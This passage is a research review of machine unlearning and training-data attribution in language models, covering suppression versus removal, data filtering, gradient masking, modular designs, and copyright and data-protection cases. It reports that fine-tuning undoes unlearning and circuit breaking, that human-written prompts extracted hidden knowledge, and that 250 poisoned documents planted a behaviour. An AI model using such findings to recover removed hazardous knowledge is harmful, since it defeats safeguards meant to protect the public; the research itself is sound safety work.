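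*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) extends the search for knowledge holes to models that accept images as well as text. In these models, a hole may come from the wording of a question, the image, or the combination of the two.

Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, explain why the two kinds of failure are hard to avoid together. If a method suppresses only the exact wording of an answer, paraphrases get through. If it suppresses a wider range of answers, it will include some that the remaining documents support. Let ρ be the probability that a model trained without the forget set would give to the suppressed answers, and let α be the most that the method allows. Whenever α is smaller than ρ, the difference between the two models' answers, measured as total variation distance, is at least

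$$\text{distance}\;\geq\;\rho-\alpha$$

Suppose a model trained only on the remaining documents would name Paris as a writer's birthplace with 30% probability. A removal method that lowers that probability below 5% is then off by more than 25 percentage points. Likewise, a refusal is correct only if a model that never saw the forget set would also have refused.

### What the benchmarks miss

The most common benchmarks make removal look more successful than it is. Models learn about TOFU's invented authors through fine-tuning, which may make the knowledge easier to erase. In Deeb and Roger's experiment with birthdays taught by fine-tuning, removal by gradient difference or by training on wrong answers left less than 35% of the accuracy recoverable, far less than for facts learned in pretraining. Guessing would give about 25%. Deeb and Roger caution that they tried only one such dataset.

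TOFU results also depend on how researchers score the answers. One common measure, ROUGE, counts the words an answer shares with the correct one. Lee and colleagues tested how well different measures separate models that trained on the forget set from models that did not. Given one of each, a researcher would correctly identify the model that trained on the forget set about 72% of the time using ROUGE, and about 97% of the time using a patching score that Lee and colleagues designed themselves.

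WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, has different weaknesses. Some of its questions rely on the same information, and others test skills rather than facts, so retraining a model on some questions could teach it to answer others. Deeb and Roger had to filter the questions before using them. Bogen and colleagues add that a multiple-choice score is only a proxy for whether unsafe knowledge appears in a model's answers.

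MUSE, which tests the removal of memorized text, measures privacy by whether someone could tell from the model's outputs that it had been trained on a text. Lee and colleagues propose combining such output-based measures with a measure of the model's internals. NPO and SimNPO swapped places in the ranking when they did this for TOFU. Wang and colleagues object that neither TOFU nor MUSE tests for facts a model can reconstruct. Cong and colleagues criticize the neat division into a forget set and a retain set, because many real questions fall between the two.

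Tests of relearning can also mislead. On the BLUR benchmark, training on text about the same topic restored the most forgotten content. Yoon and colleagues point out that the benchmark's sets of text differed in size, so some models received more training than others. With equal training, most of the difference in restored content disappeared. For *Harry Potter* trivia, even "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text restored about as much as passages about the characters.

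### When suppression may be enough

Most of these tests require access that ordinary users lack. Relearning requires changing the weights, and patching requires reading the activations. Someone who types questions into a company's chatbot can do neither. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* accepts that suppression holds against such users under standard conditions, and Deeb and Roger grant that safety may require only making information hard enough to reach.

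Suppression is also enough for some requests. Bogen and colleagues compare it with a 2019 ruling by the European Union's highest court, which required Google to hide certain search results from users in member states but not necessarily to delete the underlying data.

It is hard to judge when knowledge has become difficult enough to extract. Deeb and Roger cite earlier research in which a model treated with RMU resisted many automated attempts to extract hidden knowledge but revealed it in response to prompts written by people. A developer can test only some of the prompts that users might try, so a good result may overstate the protection. Tests for removal may be stricter than a chatbot needs, but they don't depend on anticipating every prompt.

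The case for suppression is much weaker for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it, and Xiao and colleagues warn that even training for an unrelated purpose can undo the removal. A company that hosts its own model runs a similar risk whenever it updates the model, so Xu and colleagues recommend repeating the tests after later changes. They also recommend checking more than the weights, because a chatbot's search index or saved memories may still contain the deleted information and supply it to the model again.

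## Can models be built so that content is easier to trace and remove?

Developers apply unlearning methods after training has spread the unwanted content across weights that also store other knowledge. They can avoid much of this difficulty by deciding before training which weights each kind of text may change, so that they know which weights to delete later. The simplest option is to leave the unwanted text out of the training data.

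### Leaving the text out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with the kind of biology covered by WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens.

The filter used key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. Software searched the training data for these terms, and more than 90% of documents contained too few of them to need further checking. The strictest filter discarded all the others, which made up 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A milder version sent the flagged documents from the last stage of training to a small classifier, which cleared almost half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

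The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately instead of comparing four options. Their general knowledge did not noticeably decline. It was also very hard to teach them the filtered-out material, even with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology. Several hundred steps or fewer usually undo safeguards that developers add after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one such safeguard, called circuit breaking, but did not improve the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

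A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a paper's abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. A chatbot with web search could therefore look up much of what its developers left out. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using such abstracts, but every combination of defences failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

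### What label errors do to a filter

Filters miss some hazardous text and remove some harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the hazardous documents, but 56% of the documents it removes are harmless. A more lenient setting would keep more of the harmless documents but let more hazardous text through.

Even a small amount of text missed by a filter can matter. Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep them from learning Spanish. When the filter missed a small share of the Spanish stories, the models became much better at predicting Spanish. Larger models may need more accurate filters, since 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a behaviour in models of very different sizes.

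### Reserving weights for unwanted text

In 2024 Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing, which trains the model on the unwanted text but confines most of what it learns to a chosen part of the network. Developers delete that part afterwards. A mask controls which weights each text can change:

$$\Delta W=-\eta\; m\odot\big(g\,x^{\top}\big)$$

This is the ordinary update for one token, except that *m* is a table of ones and zeros that depends on the text's label, and ⊙ multiplies two tables entry by entry. Suppose the second row of a two-by-two matrix is reserved for Spanish. With *g* = (0.5, −1) and *x* = (1, 2), the masked gradient for a Spanish token is

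$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\odot\begin{pmatrix}0.5&1\\-1&-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\-1&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

so the first row stays as it was.

Cloud's version does not mask the weights' gradients directly. It blocks the gradient at neurons outside the reserved part as the training software works backwards through the network. This protects the weights that feed into those neurons, but not the weights that carry their activations onwards. It also changes the signal that reaches earlier layers, which distorts their updates. Selective gradient masking, the method in *Beyond Data Filtering*, avoids both problems by computing every gradient normally and then setting some of them to zero:

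1. Before training, the developers reserve a few attention heads and neurons in every layer for the forget set.
2. For text labelled "forget", the whole network makes the predictions, but only the reserved weights change.
3. For text labelled "retain", the software switches the reserved weights off, so the other weights learn to work without them.
4. For text without a clear label, training proceeds as usual and can change any weight.
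5. After training, the developers set the reserved weights to zero.

Without the third step, the rest of the network could come to depend on the reserved weights, and deleting them would damage unrelated abilities.

The method can also limit the harm from unwanted text that nobody labelled. Suppose a model's output is the sum of a reserved weight and an ordinary weight, both starting at 0, and training on Spanish text moves the output towards 1. Labelled Spanish text moves the reserved weight to 1. When unlabelled Spanish text follows, the output is already correct, so the gradient is zero and the ordinary weight stays at 0. A filtered model has no reserved weight, so the same text would move its ordinary weight towards 1.

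Cloud and colleagues called this effect absorption. Shilov and colleagues found evidence of it when they measured a trained model's gradients without masking. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the reserved weights than in the others.

### How well masking works

The Spanish experiment used a model with 64 million weights and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer. With a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model saw 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After the researchers deleted the reserved weights, it predicted Spanish only about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the other weights. Larger models leaked a smaller share, which is encouraging, but the models tested ranged only from 8 million to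 64 million weights.

In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using real topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. These labels apply to whole articles, so an article labelled "medicine" may still teach some biology. They compared masking with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. On the neighbouring subjects, the masked model did better than the strictly filtered one and worse than the weakly filtered one.

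They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture that was half biology, until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything.

| Method | Steps needed | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Some of the masked model's resistance to relearning may come from its being a slightly worse model overall. The researchers stopped training a weakly filtered model early so that it predicted general text as well as the masked one, and the two relearned biology at about the same rate in the later stages. Matching a filtered model is still a good result, and far better than RMU's.

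Masking makes training on general text about 5–6% less efficient. The models are also tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured how well the models predicted biology text, not whether they could answer dangerous questions.

### Modules for separate subjects

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds small modules to each MLP block, one per subject. Text on virology passes through the main block and the virology module. It always updates the module but only sometimes updates the shared weights. A company could then keep the virology module on for approved laboratories and switch it off for everyone else.

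Removal is measured by comparing each model with an ordinary one partway through training. A score of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. Even perfect filtering doesn't bring the score to zero, because a model learns much of the language in any subject from other text. In a test on children's stories, a model that had never trained on stories about deadlines still scored 0.65 on them.

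The main experiment used models with 800 million weights and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With complete labels, GRAM and a simpler design both removed subjects about as well as filtering. The simpler design trains a model on data outside the four subjects, then adds a small adapter for each subject. Unlike GRAM's modules, the adapters interfered with one another when several were on at once. Four modules allow 16 combinations from one training run, while filtering would need a separate run for each.

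The methods differed more when Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels, with average scores on removed subjects of 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion weights, though the researchers trained each of the two largest sizes only once.

### Modules that owners can withdraw

Ownership can be easier to label than subject matter, since a publisher knows which archive is its own. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe a model from Ai2 that uses ownership to divide the weights. It is a mixture of experts, a design in which each layer has several alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The layer's output is

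$$y=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k}p_i(x)\,M_i(x),\qquad p=\text{softmax}(r_1\cdot x,\;r_2\cdot x,\dots)$$

where *Mᵢ* is an expert, *rᵢ* is the router's vector for it, and softmax turns the router's scores into positive shares that add up to 1.

Each data owner starts with a copy of a public model and trains one new expert, *Mᵢ*, and its router vector, *rᵢ*, while every other weight stays fixed. Owners don't have to share their text or train at the same time, because every new expert learns to operate alongside the same public one. An owner can withdraw by having *Mᵢ* and *rᵢ* deleted. No other weights have trained on the owner's text, so the deletion removes its influence exactly and no relearning tests are needed.

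An optional last step slightly weakens the guarantee. It adjusts all the router vectors together, using public passages chosen because they resemble the private data, so the choice of passages could leave a faint trace of that data in the vectors.

Shi and colleagues tested models with up to 37 billion weights and seven specialised datasets, including news, code and Reddit posts, which stood in for real private archives. Adding the experts to the public model improved its performance by 41% on average across 31 tasks. The combined model also outperformed an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data with the same amount of computation.

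Withdrawing a module, like retraining, doesn't remove what the model learned from other sources. Owners can withdraw only whole modules, so a reporter who wants one article removed from a newspaper's expert would still face the problem of removing content from a trained model, although retraining one expert takes much less computation than retraining the whole model.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

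All these methods require developers to plan before training. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead try to separate knowledge in existing models. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, such as a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion weights and 256 experts in each layer.

The software finds the eight experts in each layer that hazardous text uses most relative to general text. It copies them to create new experts and weakens the originals. Further training uses masks like those of Shilov and colleagues, so that hazardous text updates only the new experts and general text updates only the old ones. Extra loss terms train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts. Finally, the developers delete the new experts and apply a light version of RMU to the rest of the model.

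The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the biology part of WMDP, where guessing would give 25%. The last three rows show results after ordinary instruction fine-tuning on 250 million tokens with no life-science material.

| Model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Light RMU only | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
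| Experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| Light RMU only, then fine-tuned | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| Experts deleted and RMU, then fine-tuned | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuned with experts attached, then deleted | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

Deleting the new experts alone left all three models scoring far above chance, so much of the knowledge remained in the other weights. Putting the new experts back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 model raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%, which shows that they contain the knowledge. It does not show that the knowledge had left the other weights, because the experts could have learned it from the hazardous text they were trained on.

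Jin and colleagues emphasise the 42.8% for Qwen3.5 after fine-tuning. It applies when the developer fine-tunes the model with the new experts attached and deletes them just before release. Someone who downloads the released model doesn't have those experts to absorb the updates. Fine-tuning without them brought the score back to 63.0%, even though nobody was trying to restore the knowledge. That is better protection than RMU alone gives, but much weaker than the last row suggests.

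The deletion also lowered Qwen3.5's general knowledge score, from 82.4% to 77.2% before fine-tuning. Across the three models, more than half of the loss was in biology and health subjects.

### Prototypes for tracing

The designs so far make deletion easier, but a module shows at most which collection contributed to an answer. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRISM, which changes the last step of prediction so that developers can trace each prediction to smaller groups of training passages. PRISM learns thousands of vectors called prototypes. Two extra loss terms pull each prototype towards the internal state of some token in the training text, and each token's state towards its nearest prototype. A prototype therefore ends up in the middle of a group of similar contexts.

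For each prediction, PRISM compares the network's final state *z* with every prototype and keeps the few that point in the most similar directions. The similarities become the coefficients *aᵢ*, which are never negative. The scores for all possible next tokens are then

$$\ell=Wz=\sum_i a_i\,(W p_i)+W r,\qquad r=z-\sum_i a_i\,p_i$$

where *W* is the output matrix, *pᵢ* is a prototype and *r* is whatever the prototypes leave out. Suppose *z* is (3, 4) and the prototypes are (4, 0) and (0, 5). The cosine similarities are 0.6 and 0.8, so the prototypes supply (2.4, 4) and the remainder is (0.6, 0). If each coordinate is the score of one word, the first word gets 2.4 of its 3 points from the first prototype, and the second word gets all 4 from the second.

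Researchers gave a small model trained on children's stories a prompt about something broken, ending in "can be fixed with a little". One prototype, which seemed to represent set phrases, supported "bit" as the next word. Another supported "help" and "work", and a third "love" and "kindness". The researchers could display the training passages in each prototype's group.

This structure somewhat reduces the model's quality. The table compares PRISM with standard models trained on the same 10 billion tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and the benchmark figure is the average score on seven tests, in percent.

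| Training text and model size | Perplexity: standard | Perplexity: PRISM | Benchmarks: standard | Benchmarks: PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, 124 million | 21.45 | 23.56 | 44.2 | 42.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu, 350 million | 17.83 | 20.22 | 46.2 | 44.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu, 760 million | 16.18 | 18.38 | 47.4 | 45.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu, 1.6 billion | 15.24 | 15.96 | 48.9 | 49.0 |
| Nemotron, 1.6 billion | 15.50 | 17.90 | 49.7 | 47.3 |

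The near-tie at 1.6 billion weights came from a later run with different prototype settings, so it does not show that the performance gap disappears in larger models. On the Nemotron text, PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to match the standard model's performance after 10 billion. Each training step is only slightly slower, so most of the extra training time comes from needing more steps.

In return, attribution becomes much faster. Ley and colleagues apply the influence formula to the prototypes alone. Each training token uses only a few prototypes, so the software can store a short record for it instead of a full gradient. In a model with 124 million weights, scoring from these records was 470 times as fast as EK-FAC.

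There is much less evidence that the scores are right. The rankings overlapped substantially with EK-FAC's in a test with five query contexts, but EK-FAC is itself an estimate, and the researchers did not retrain any models to check the scores. The prototypes are also only at the output, so they show which training contexts left the network in a similar final state, but not which documents trained the earlier layers to produce that state.

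Developers can also suppress prototypes as a model writes. Ley and colleagues used keywords to identify 86 of the model's 16,384 prototypes as associated with sexual content, then suppressed them. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average rating for sexual content fell from 0.67 to 0.15, with almost no change in the quality of the text. The method only suppresses the behaviour, although they describe it as removal.

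### What developers must know in advance

PRISM doesn't need a list of content to remove, but developers have to adopt it before training. Prototypes that the researchers added to a finished model were much further from real training contexts than those learned from the start.

The designs for removal require someone to label examples and to decide that a subject such as biology or Spanish needs its own weights before the model learns it. Masking still works when some labels are missing, but only after the reserved weights have been trained on enough labelled examples of the subject. REX allows the decision to be made later, but it still requires a collection of the unwanted text, and it leaves more of that content in the model.

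This approach suits hazardous subjects, which developers can list beforehand, but not personal requests. A blog in the general training text, for example, has already changed the shared weights by the time someone asks a company to delete it, and no module contains it. Giving every writer a module would require far more modules than anyone has tested. Roland and colleagues tried up to 20 in a small model, and the separation weakened slightly as the number grew. They also describe work by Ghosal and others that isolates many individual facts, but at only one model size. Dai and Gifford's diffusion ensembles can remove any single image, but each removal switches off about half of the generator.

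Some content can't be separated even with perfect labels. For example, the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to make biological weapons. If a document teaches both and developers train only the virology module on it, the model loses what it learned about vaccines whenever they switch the module off. If they train the shared weights on it instead, the weapons knowledge stays in every version of the model.

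## What can attribution and removal support in disputes over credit, payment and deletion?

Most disputes concern models whose developers did not set aside separate weights for anyone's work. The owner of a work may want to prove that a developer trained on it, that an output copies it, or that it earned a share of the model's revenue. The table lists a method for each claim and the method's measured error. The figures come from experiments by Cooper and colleagues on text and by Bae and colleagues on image classifiers.

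| Claim | Method | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trained on the work | Training records or, failing that, a test of whether the model completes long passages | The 50-token test missed over 99% of the passages the model had trained on |
| An output copies the work | Comparison of the two, with a check for chance | The model completed 1.84% of unseen passages for 10 tokens, and 0.04% for 50 |
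| The owner is due a share of revenue | Influence scores | Correlations with actual retraining ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 |

### Was the work in the training data?

A developer's own records or admissions are the best evidence of what a model was trained on. In two major European cases decided in November 2025, the developer accepted at least part of the claim that it had trained on the disputed works. In Munich, the music-rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics, and the court treated OpenAI's use of the lyrics in training as undisputed (Gesetze Bayern, 2025).

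The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in the High Court in London. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Stability conceded that it had trained on at least some of Getty's pictures. The judge, Joanna Smith, said the model could not have put Getty's watermark on the pictures it generated unless its training data had included watermarked ones. The watermark was evidence that the model had trained on pictures from Getty's archive, but it did not identify which ones.

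An owner without such admissions can test whether the model completes passages from the work. At the rate in the table, a single passage has a 0.74% chance of giving a match. With 500 passages, the chance of at least one match is

$$1-(1-0.0074)^{500}\approx 0.98$$

if the passages are independent and as easy to memorize as the Wikipedia text in the experiment. The test can therefore help a newspaper, but a poet with one short poem would probably learn nothing from it.

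California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, when the developer collected them, and whether they include copyrighted material or personal information. If the summary names a public collection, a copyright owner can search it for their work. But developers don't have to list individual works, so a summary that mentions only public web pages doesn't show whether they used a particular blog. These summaries also can't show how much any work influenced an output.

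### Do the weights contain copies?

GEMA gathered its evidence by asking ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were. The answers differed from the original lyrics but were clearly recognizable. OpenAI objected that users can provoke such outputs. To demonstrate, it wrote 13 small riddles whose answers together formed lines from two German hits. The court saw little resemblance between these riddles and GEMA's short questions. It also considered the lyrics too long and complex to appear by chance, and concluded that the models had memorized them.

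OpenAI argued that its models' parameters reflect patterns learned from the whole training set. The court held that exactly how memorization works doesn't matter if the lyrics can be reproduced from the model. European law covers copies in any form, including MP3 files, which discard part of the recording. GEMA also didn't have to show which parameters held a lyric. The court would count even text extractable only with full access to the parameters. That seems to include much of the book text that Cooper and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 70B, even if it never appears in an ordinary answer.

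EU law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to extract information. The court accepted that the exception covers copies made to prepare training data, but not copies that remain in the model.

Getty dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that any of the training took place in the United Kingdom. Its remaining copyright argument was that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" because Stability had copied Getty's pictures to make it. Getty did not claim that the model's weights contained the pictures. Smith accepted that an infringing copy can be intangible, but ruled that it must have contained a copy at some point, and that these weights never had.

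One expert compared the weights of an early version of Stable Diffusion, a 3.44-gigabyte file, with a training collection of about 220 terabytes. The file is too small to store every picture, but it could hold about 34,000 compressed pictures of 100 kilobytes each. The experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce near-identical copies of training images, but the court had no evidence that it had memorized any of Getty's.

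On 31 July 2026 the Munich court also ruled against Suno, a company whose AI generates music. The case concerned six songs, and n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026) names "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young" among them. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court found separate infringements in the training, the memorization, the offering of the model and the outputs. The court applied American law to the training, which took place in the United States, and found that Suno had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions to obtain the songs. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that Suno must pay damages.

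The Suno ruling does not directly contradict the London one, although The Freelance says it does. The London court never had to decide whether a model that had memorized particular works would contain copies of them.

The law is still unsettled. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending before a higher court in Munich. In a December 2025 High Court ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on what she called a novel and important point of law. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, but the appeal won't settle every UK question about AI and copyright, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot, according to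 Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, though such opinions do not bind the court.

Critics of the Munich rulings think the rulings define a copy too broadly. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, argues that memorization is incidental to training, and that treating it as infringement undermines the exception for data mining. The comparison with MP3 files is also limited, because an MP3 file plays the same song every time, while the probability that a model produces a passage depends on the prompt.

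For some works, though, that probability is high enough to make the court's description reasonable. Llama 3.1 70B has memorized nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* novel and almost none of *Sandman Slim*. Whether weights contain a copy therefore depends on the work and the model, and can't be settled by general claims that models store their training data or only learn patterns.

### Can a lack of influence disprove access?

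In American copyright cases, owners who can't prove copying directly usually try to show that the defendant had access to their work and produced something similar. Dai and Gifford suggest that attribution decay "ostensibly provides a refutation of access". If removing any one work leaves a picture unchanged, a developer could argue that the picture did not come from that work. Dai told Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, that companies could demonstrate such a removal in court. Dai also finds it ironic that, if training on people's work is infringement, doing more of it makes each output less infringing.

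But access to a work does not show that the work influenced an output. Dai and Gifford knew their generators had trained on every image in their training sets, yet removing an image often changed very little. A work with no measurable effect on one output may still have affected others, or it may be one of several interchangeable sources. Yavuz adds that the developer may be liable for the training even if an output is unattributable. The Munich court likewise treated Suno's training and its outputs as separate infringements.

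Dai and Gifford also propose guaranteeing unattributable pictures by generating repeatedly until one has a small enough counterfactual radius. An exact copy of a famous photograph could pass this test if 100 people had posted the photograph and each person's images counted as a separate unit, because removing any one unit would change nothing. Dai and Yavuz discuss a similar case, in which a model trained without any of David Hockney's works might still draw something like *A Bigger Splash* because its training data included parodies and glimpses of the painting. The resemblance would still come indirectly from Hockney.

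Reliable attribution would show whether an output resembles a work because of copying or coincidence. In MIT's account of the study, James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, says the study gives reason to expect attribution to fail for the models people care about, and that courts will therefore need other ways to assess copying.

The GEMA judgment shows one way to do this, by combining both proof that the developer used a text and a match too long to be a coincidence. Cooper and colleagues' comparison with newer books by the same author can estimate how likely a coincidental match is. These methods work for memorized text but offer little help with a picture that merely resembles an artist's style.

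### Paying for influence

*Computational Copyright* (2023) proposes royalties for AI-generated music based on how much each creator's data contributed to an output. A streaming service knows which song a listener played, but these royalties would require attribution, which the paper treats as the fundamental technical problem. Venable's *Attribution, Compensation, and Economics* (2026) notes that some companies consider detailed attribution unrealistic.

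Some companies are selling attribution for music models. According to Water and Music's *How music AI attribution actually works*, Musical AI, Sureel and Soundverse promise to track influence within the model, while LANDR, Source Audio and Lemonaide divide payments by how much each owner contributed to the dataset. Sony AI says in *Protecting Creators Rights in the Age of AI* that it is confident researchers can determine which training data influenced a song. Its researchers applied an unlearning method to a text-to-music generator in *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*.

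A company can promise to track influence without having measured its error rate. If it assigns a song 2% of an output, it should be able to show what happens to similar outputs when it retrains the model without that song. Measurements from other fields are discouraging. When Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 attribution methods on language models, the rankings differed so much that the choice of method could decide who gets paid.

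Even perfect measurements of each song's influence would not determine how to divide the money. If either of two songs would have been enough to produce an output, removing just one would not change it, so payment by leave-one-out effect gives both owners nothing. Shapley values would split the money equally, but an owner could then get a larger share by adding copies of a song to the training data. Whoever runs such a scheme would have to find duplicates before paying anyone.

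Influence is also different from infringement, because a song could get a high attribution score for a tempo or chord sequence that nobody owns. McBrearty (2026), in *AI Music Attribution Is Not Copyright Clearance*, calls these payment tools nonsensical from a copyright standpoint, but allows that this may not matter. The parties to a contract can still agree to pay for influence of this kind.

Contracts can also avoid measuring influence. The music company Klay has licences from all three major labels and trains only on licensed music, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Music Poses Legal Quandaries Around Transparency*. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit, about $3,000 for each eligible book it had downloaded from pirate libraries, regardless of how much the book had influenced its models. Such payments depend on records of what a company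 used, which are much firmer evidence than influence scores.

Giving credit is easier if the system looks up sources as it answers. Hardinges and Bejan argue in a July 2026 Creative Commons essay that AI systems can credit their sources often enough that nobody should accept missing credit as inevitable. Claude can copy exact passages from a user's files into its answer. The small open Pleias-RAG models write out the supporting quotations themselves, which is more flexible but can't guarantee that every quotation is accurate. Neither approach identifies the writers whose work trained the model.

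### What deletion requires

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, for example if a company processed it unlawfully. Applying this to a dataset is fairly simple. The article does not mention trained models, so whether it applies to one again depends on what the weights contain.

Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in 2024 that language models do not store personal data. On that view, people can demand changes to a system's training data and outputs, but not to its weights. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, was more cautious that December, saying that regulators must judge each model separately. Under its opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of obtaining the personal data it was trained on, whether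 through deliberate extraction or ordinary questions, using any means that someone is reasonably likely to try. A California law, AB 1008, similarly provides that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it.

To meet the European test, the developer needs evidence that realistic attempts to extract the personal data fail. A low influence score would not be enough. If 300 web pages give someone's address, each page may have almost no influence, but the model can still reveal the address. For an open-weight model, the extraction attempts could include fine-tuning, which often restores content that unlearning had only hidden. The Board also notes that regulators can order a company to erase an entire model.

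Copyright cases can lead to similar demands. In the London case, Stability blocked the prompts that had produced Getty's examples of infringing pictures. Getty then dropped its claim about outputs, because the blocks had largely achieved what it wanted. In the Munich case, filtering ChatGPT's answers would not be enough, because the court also prohibited copies of the lyrics within the models, and a filter would leave those in place.

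OpenAI told the Munich court that such an order would force it to stop operating in Germany, and asked for at least six months to adapt. It also noted that the lyrics are freely available online. Retraining would therefore remove the lyrics from the model only if OpenAI also found and excluded the copies on other websites.
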